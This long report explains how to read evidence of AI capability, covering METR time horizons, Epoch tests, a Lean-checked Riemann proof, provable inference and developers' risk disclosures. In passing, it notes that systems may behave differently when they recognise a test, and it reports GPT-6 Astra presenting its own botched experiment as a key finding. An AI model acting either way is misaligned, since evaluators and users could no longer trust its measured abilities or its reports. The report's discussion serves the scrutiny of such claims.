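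In May METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans almost 11 months of progress. METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A reader could conclude that Mythos Preview was very capable on long software tasks, but not that it was twice as capable as a system with a horizon of 8 hours.

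### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on capabilities that matter for AI research, and warns that these have become harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

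The systems did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. The systems graded the arguments less well than people did. Both tasks bear on whether AI could take over AI research, a question METR had examined from inside Anthropic in an assessment published earlier that month.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives two differing accounts of the evaluation-design task. It reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, when models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The second account is more informative for someone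 tracking capability gains, because a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero while the designs were getting better.

Capability is becoming harder to measure partly because the tasks are longer. METR could pay several programmers to spend an hour each on a problem, but timing several people on a month-long project is slow and expensive, so the human times for the longest tasks have to be estimates. Judgement-heavy work is also hard to measure because no program can score it, so experts have to read every answer. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. On any task, a system may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

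### Do company data contradict the chart?

The day after the update appeared, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI performs far worse on real work than METR's chart implies. He used data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable systems on 1 September, he gives a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That would make the internal horizons about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

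Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and other conversions give very different results. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, so by that rule its 80% horizon would be about four hours, a seventh of Naam's figure.

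But the conversion cannot explain the whole gap. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, twice the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI a year later, with much newer systems. The systems at OpenAI presumably did not get worse in that year, so the two horizons must measure different things.

The tasks are different. METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas a researcher's request to an AI agent may be vague or depend on last week's conversation. METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times may not be comparable either. If OpenAI's figures assume an employee who knows the project, a 12-minute job on its scale could take the newcomers METR timed an hour.

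Impossible tasks could matter even more, and Naam lists them among the objections he has received. If 10% of the tasks that staff give an AI are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, the system must complete 89% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon by more than half. If 19% are impossible, it must complete almost 99% of the rest, and its 80% horizon shrinks to about a thirtieth. That would be nearly enough to produce Naam's 33-fold gap without any difference in capability. The 50% horizon would fall by only about 40% in that case, so comparing the two sources at 50% would help show whether impossible tasks are the cause.

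Naam's argument about growth is harder to answer, because a constant difference in definitions would not change the growth rate. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But four months covers only about one doubling on METR's trend, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the gain. OpenAI could settle the question by running successive models on the same internal tasks.

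OpenAI agrees that the gap exists. According to Newsroom America, the company reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI, and METR makes the same point about an eight-hour horizon on its page. But Naam's evidence does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, or that capability on them has stopped rising.

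### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has compared its index with how well models do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the required points on average. The two were also only 2 points apart on the index.

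Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so a score of 65% did not mean the models could do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check that the report was finished would have missed this mistake.

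*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the successors of the October leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. On Epoch's own tasks, however, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

This doesn't make Fable better for all purposes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models that month on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. An index score summarises many tests, so two systems can reach the same score with different strengths. A ministry that wants to know whether AI can do a particular kind of work has to test it on that work.

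Tests based on real work also become too easy. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing mastered tasks makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but if testers keep doing it, the average score can stay level while capability rises.

### Questions to ask about a capability chart

1. Do the best systems still get clearly different scores? If they bunch near the top, the test can no longer register progress.
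2. What does one step up the vertical axis mean? It may be a share of questions, an arbitrary unit or a doubling of task length, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.
3. What success rate does the chart use? A 50% time horizon can be five times as long as the 80% horizon for the same system.
4. How wide are the intervals, and are there enough hard tasks to support the highest points?
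5. Did someone measure each point, or convert it from another measure?
6. Who judged success, and how closely do the tasks resemble the work that matters for the decision?
7. Who ran the tests, how well did they equip the systems, and did they publish every result?

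## Using results that an outsider can check

Even a reader who questions a capability chart closely has to take the testers' word for most of the answers. Some achievements require much less trust because they are hard to produce and easy to check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, a researcher from Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 in August 2026, crediting three people and Claude. Such a matrix is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had constructed one before. A laptop can check it in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The person running the check does not need to know how anyone found the matrix.

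### Four kinds of checkable result

The clearest cases come from mathematics. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in a social media post in July that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture said that if a set of polynomial formulas meets a certain condition, the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. Algebra software can confirm that a proposed counterexample meets the condition but gives the same output for two different inputs. Longer arguments need a formal proof, in which a program checks every step.

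The result of a contest is easy to check when the rules determine a winner. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate without understanding the moves that led to it.

When an AI system reports a flaw in a popular program, outsiders can check whether the vendor issues a fix. By issuing one, the vendor admits that the flaw exists, which it would rather deny. The fix does not show how serious the flaw was or whether the AI found it unaided.

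A forecaster can also seal a prediction. She writes it in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that practically no other file shares. After the event she releases the file, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches. This stops her from rewriting the prediction but not from making several. If she seals 32 files, one for every possible set of answers to five yes-or-no questions, she can release the one with every answer right and not mention the other 31.

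### Two chess engines that no club player can tell apart

A contest can reveal differences in skill between players who are far better than the people watching. Chess's Elo system uses the same formula as Arena's ratings, but in chess the formula gives a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

A strong club player rated 2000 should score about 0.00018 points a game against an engine rated 3500 and 0.0001 against one rated 3600. Even if all her points came from draws, she would need about 180,000 games against each engine to tell them apart at the usual standard of 5% significance and 80% power. At ten games a day, both sets of games would take almost a century. If the engines play each other instead, the stronger one should score about 64%, and 100 games are enough to show the difference.

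She still has to trust the organisers to enforce the rules and give both engines equal time and hardware, since a faster computer can make the weaker program win. She also has to know where the ratings come from, because Elo ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who play each other, and engines get theirs mostly by playing other engines. A 3500 from an engine list and a 2000 from a chess club are not quite on the same scale, so the 0.00018 figure is a rough extrapolation. The 64% figure is more reliable because both engines belong to the same pool.

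### What the computers checked in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Anthropic had held a ceremony for its stock-market listing the day before, and Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math* (2026) carried a photograph from it. Anthropic had a lot to gain if people believed the news, but outsiders could check the proof without trusting the company.

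Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, without an ordinary paper. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof traces its argument back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand, which took about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, but AI now writes them in days.

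Lean confirms that the steps prove the theorem as written, but not that the theorem means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mismatch can also be innocent. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

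The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's public library of mathematics, and the certification covered four points:

- The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.
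- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

Using different checkers matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. An error would now have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

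Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the proof on a large server. The verdicts came from separate checking programs, although Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which may seem circular. Sutherland posted the files and commands that others need to repeat the checks.

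Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could explain it to each other, and they are still working to understand it. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check that *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes. Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses, though the Lean version has no such gaps.

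### What the proof shows about Claude

Outsiders can't use Lean to check who had the ideas, so they depend on Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to a situation where they might apply. Then, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's suggestions included how long a chain of a certain construction should be, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The letter's timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November.

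The proof therefore justifies the belief that, by November 2026, an expert mathematician working with Claude could solve a problem that had been open since 1859. It doesn't show that Claude could have solved it alone, or that a mathematician with less intuition for the problem would have succeeded.

It had been just as easy to read too much into an earlier failure. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a different new result in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. That was a fair account of the August paper, but a poor guide to what a better-directed effort could do three months later. A failure doesn't establish the limit of a system's capability, although a success does establish a minimum.

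Commentators disagree about how far the floor extends beyond mathematics. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should generalise to anything that can be tested, including improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers that possible, but also imagines a world in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems and struggles to plan a wedding. The proof alone can't show which of these is right. METR's finding that systems do worse on tasks requiring judgement somewhat supports the uneven outcome Williams imagines, at least for now.

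Yudkowsky is more persuasive on a narrower point. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over decades, as a warning sign, so it is harder to argue that the problem just happened to suit AI, as a sceptic could about the famous problems AI solved earlier. Forecasters also had not expected it to be solved so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Anyone who shared those expectations should now think AI is considerably more capable in mathematics than they did before.

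### Open problems as a standing test

One famous proof doesn't show how often AI succeeds on hard problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" and offers a fixed set of problems as a "denominator" for measuring the success rate. The set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, grew to 50 problems in July 2026, and Epoch has since removed at least one. Each problem was unsolved when Epoch chose it and has a verifier, a program that can recognise a correct solution. The Hadamard matrix problem was in the set.

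Epoch AI typically gives each leading company's flagship model four runs at every problem, with up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output per run. If the verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician confirms it before Epoch adds it to the main chart. With only four runs, a system that has a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all four about two-thirds of the time.

A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, so the test avoids a common weakness of benchmarks. But this works only once per problem, because later models may have read the published solution. OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers and could privately check any number of answers. An accepted answer would still be a real discovery, but it would not be equivalent to a success within four runs. Epoch also counts solutions from outside its own tests, as it did with the matrix, so the fixed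 set of problems can be attempted any number of times.

A problem may remain unsolved because of a flaw in the test rather than a limit in AI's abilities. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions, and another because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

Assigning credit has also been difficult. When a team solved a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, one member said it would probably be impossible to clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch at first marked the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Based on Alpöge's letter, the Riemann proof would belong in that category.

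### Proving which model answered

Checking an answer does not reveal which system produced it. An evaluator may publish a report on one model while a company serves customers a cheaper one, and customers could not reliably detect the switch from their conversations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove which model was used. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, to a particular model. It can then supply with an answer a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. The method uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which can keep parts of the computation secret, so a customer could check the proof without seeing the model's internal numbers.

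Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating it. That rules out proving every answer, but spot checks might be practical. Suppose a service secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers. A regulator who demanded proofs for 100 past answers picked at random would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. The proofs would take about as much computing as 7,000 to 9,500 ordinary answers.

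Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs would not show that an answer was correct, that nobody had put a human expert's hints in the prompt, or that the company had no stronger model in reserve.

### How to read the next one

The first thing to check is who chose the task and when. A problem that outsiders named beforehand is much better evidence than an example the developer picked after seeing the results, because the developer can always find a flattering one.

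Outsiders also need to know how many attempts the developer made. If a system has a 1% chance of solving each problem of a certain type, a developer that tries 500 of them can expect five successes. Each would pass every check, and together they would make an impressive announcement, even though the system failed 99% of the time. Anyone who wants to rely on the system needs to know that failure rate, which can't be worked out from the verified successes alone.

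Third, outsiders need to know what help the system had. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, but stresses the human research that came before. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations. A proof checker can't settle that dispute, and the answer affects how much credit the model deserves.

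Cost matters most when the capability is dangerous. A software flaw is equally real whether an AI system found it for $100 or $1 million, but far more people could afford to find another at the lower price.

Finally, an outsider can ask who checked the result and whether they would have reported a failure. The Riemann proof does well on both questions because the files were public, the checkers came from several sources, and anyone who had found a gap would have become famous.

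Even a result that meets every criterion comes from a field where results are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster there than elsewhere. AI could become much better at legal advice without ever producing a result that can be checked this way, because no program can certify that a clause in a tenant's lease is unenforceable.

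## Reading what developers disclose and what they leave out

Outsiders can't verify for themselves most of what a developer knows about its own systems, so they depend on documents the developer writes. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. A risk report, which Anthropic first published in February 2026, assesses the danger from all of a company's models together, including some it has not released. *Section 2*, an outside summary of one Anthropic system card, adds that when a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how that model affects the last risk report. The developer chooses most of what goes into these documents, so readers also have to interpret what they leave out.

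### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who know the quality of their goods will end up revealing it even if nobody forces them to, an effect called unravelling.

Suppose ten developers have tested their safeguards against misuse and received ten different scores, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Customers know this, but not who got which score. Any developer can publish its score for free, and none can lie about it. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5, for each of them, so the developers with scores of 6 to 10 gain by publishing. Once they do, customers know that the silent developers scored between 1 and 5, and assume 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 then publish, the assumption drops to 2, and the developer with a 3 publishes too. The assumption drops to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes.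 Only the developer with a 1 is left, and customers can infer its score even if it stays silent.

This no longer holds if publishing harms the developer. Suppose a published score helps rivals, and this hurts a developer as much as losing 2 points of reputation. A developer with a 5 would end up with the equivalent of a 3, which is what customers assume about silent developers anyway. Only those with a 6 or more gain by publishing, so half the scores stay hidden.

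It also fails if customers don't know who ran the test. If we add ten developers that are just as good on average but never tested their safeguards, a silent developer may simply have no score to disclose. Customers' estimate for a silent developer then settles at about 4.6, and the developers that scored 1 to 4 can hide among the untested ones.

Treating a developer's silence as a sign of the worst case also requires that outsiders can verify what the developer publishes and that they agree on which results are bad. With AI, they often don't agree. A high score for finding software flaws appeals to a security firm but alarms a regulator, so the two can't both treat silence as a sign of the result they consider worst.

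Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose it truthfully or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on what the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers trusted silence too much. The 2015 version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* attributes the scarcity of voluntary disclosure in real markets to this failure to infer bad news from silence.

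Feedback also changed the outcome in Biermann and colleagues' experiment with the biased algorithm. Readers of AI risk reports get very little feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer left out. If they assume a 4 for every silent developer in the example, developers with a 1, 2 or 3 do better by saying nothing. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

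### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A developer wants customers and investors to think its systems are very capable. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The company stood to raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion, and each extra dollar on the share price would bring in about $800 million more.

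The same developer also has reasons to make its models look less capable. If a model crosses a threshold in the developer's safety policy, the developer may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release. Legislators may respond to an alarming result with new rules, and rivals may use the details to learn which methods work.

Both motives can distort the same document. In the chapters of a system card that customers read, a developer can report the model's best benchmarks and use the most favourable setup. In the chapters on danger, it can put less work into elicitation, set a threshold that the model just misses, or report that a result is below the threshold without saying by how much. A statement therefore deserves more weight when it goes against the developer's interest with the audience it addresses.

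It isn't always clear whether a company gains more by playing its risks up or down. Lü (吕, 2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, treats the risks that Anthropic disclosed in August as advertising, meant to show investors that the company was still at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the share prospectus that followed in October played the danger down "quite a lot", although the company's core business plan was to have AI improve AI. A company could do both, since investors may want a powerful product but worry about a catastrophe.

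### February: a survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

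The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The regulator in the earlier example, who should act at any probability above 10%, would have needed to know which estimate was right.

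Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But if a company follows up only with people who gave worrying answers, the number of such answers can only go down.

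One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR listed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered. METR dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

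The survey's wording may have biased the answers too. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the label above the key question mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their own work, because the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged that effect.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not rule out a large speed-up in research. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research. But if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could be much faster even with people still choosing the direction.

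METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use did not exist before the release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. When METR finished its review on 27 April, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

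### August: less than a factor of 2

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can now reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

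Doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capability also depends on computing power for training, which AI assistance does not increase. To double overall progress, software therefore has to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where their labour and their experiments matter equally, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI has not doubled its progress even when its staff already work several times faster.

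In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic went on to write that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

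The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but concealed how close that guess was to the threshold. If such an estimate had a standard error of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, an estimate of 1.97 would mean about a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2, while an estimate of 1.5 would mean about a 5% chance. "Less than a factor of 2" describes both cases, and a regulator should treat them very differently. Even if the 46% is somewhat too high, since Anthropic suspected an overestimate, it was still uncertain in July whether the threshold had been crossed, and the public wording hid that uncertainty. The wording suited Anthropic, which had reasons to stay below its own threshold, but that doesn't prove Anthropic chose it for this reason.

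METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

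*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anyone who compared only the ratings would have missed most of the change.

### November: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's view then changed quickly, and Zinner traced the change through three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and by then it also said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

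The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's progress as a whole. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those would have missed the news.

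Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense for a warning threshold, because benchmark scores show how productive the research behind a finished model was, and so reveal an acceleration only after it has been under way for some time. But outsiders can't test the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's separate assessment of the acceleration itself could not make up for the missing details, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help rivals.

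The statement was unwelcome to anyone hoping the threshold was far off, but it appeared in a document for investors, who may be glad that progress is speeding up. It would be stronger evidence if it had hurt Anthropic with every audience. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version, provides some support. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic's statement, she concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

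### Models that the public never meets

A developer can use a model internally as soon as it is useful, but before selling it, the company has to test it, add safeguards and find enough computing power to serve customers. Some models never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best public model, and did not plan to release it.

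Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the test. Lü reports that it was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a wide margin of error. On CoBench, a set of 449 real research and engineering problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, a gap very unlikely to be chance. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5, though that difference could be chance. People who judged Anthropic's research capability by its latest public model would have underestimated it.

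They might also have misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in speed, could explain the index scores of Anthropic's public models alone. He argues that this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. That number is imprecise, but it means even a released model may do more inside the company than outside it.

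A public model shows the minimum its developer has. An outsider can make a rough estimate of how far ahead the developer's internal systems are by multiplying the pace of progress by the delay before release. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an internet forum post, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. If the company uses each model for two months before launching it (an invented figure), its internal systems are about 5 points ahead of the public model on launch day. At half that pace, they would be about 2.5 points ahead. If the delay stays the same, doubling the pace of progress therefore doubles the gap between what the company has and what the public can try.

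Models that the developer holds back add to this gap. dprkay noticed that two of Anthropic's unreleased models had the same dates as public ones on METR's chart and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. This suggests that Anthropic was not holding back a model that was far more capable on general tests. The comparison is weaker evidence about specialised work, as the CoBench scores show, and it doesn't cover models that Anthropic finished after METR collected its data.

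### Five questions for the next report

1. **What exactly is the claim?** Look for the models it covers, the threshold and the date. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, a month before publication. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's November update found, they grow by about a fifth in a month. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier.

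2. **What evidence does the developer show?** Ask whether that evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. Anthropic admitted in August, according to Lü, that its most concrete task-based tests were saturated. A model's score on such a test can't show that it is no more dangerous than the last one.

3. **What has the developer withheld, and did it matter?** METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside four large developers, opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell a trivial cut from a crucial one.

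4. **What has changed since the last report?** Compare definitions as well as ratings, and check for corrections. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic at first described alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". On 25 June it corrected this to "very low". In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Someone who had saved the uncorrected card would have read "low" both times and seen no change.

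5. **What would the developer have published if the result had been bad?** Its record is some guide. In the August report Anthropic disclosed that an internal setting had switched off a filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, and that it had not noticed for almost a year. Advance notice helps too. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report, but it let METR say publicly, from start to finish, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used the veto, people would have known that a review was missing.

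## Giving certifiers a reason to tell the truth

Anthropic never used its veto over METR's review, but a reviewer who knows a developer has a veto may write more gently. The usual remedy when outsiders can't check a claim is an independent certifier, a third party that inspects quality and reports what it finds. But a certifier is also an expert whose work its audience can't judge, so hiring one doesn't solve the problem unless the certifier has a reason to be honest. Economists studying mechanics and doctors first worked out when experts have such a reason.

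### Three ways to cheat a customer

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. The expert finds out which problem it is and can then cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment: she provides the cheap treatment for a major problem.
- Overtreatment: she provides the expensive treatment for a minor problem.
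- Overcharging: she provides the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one.

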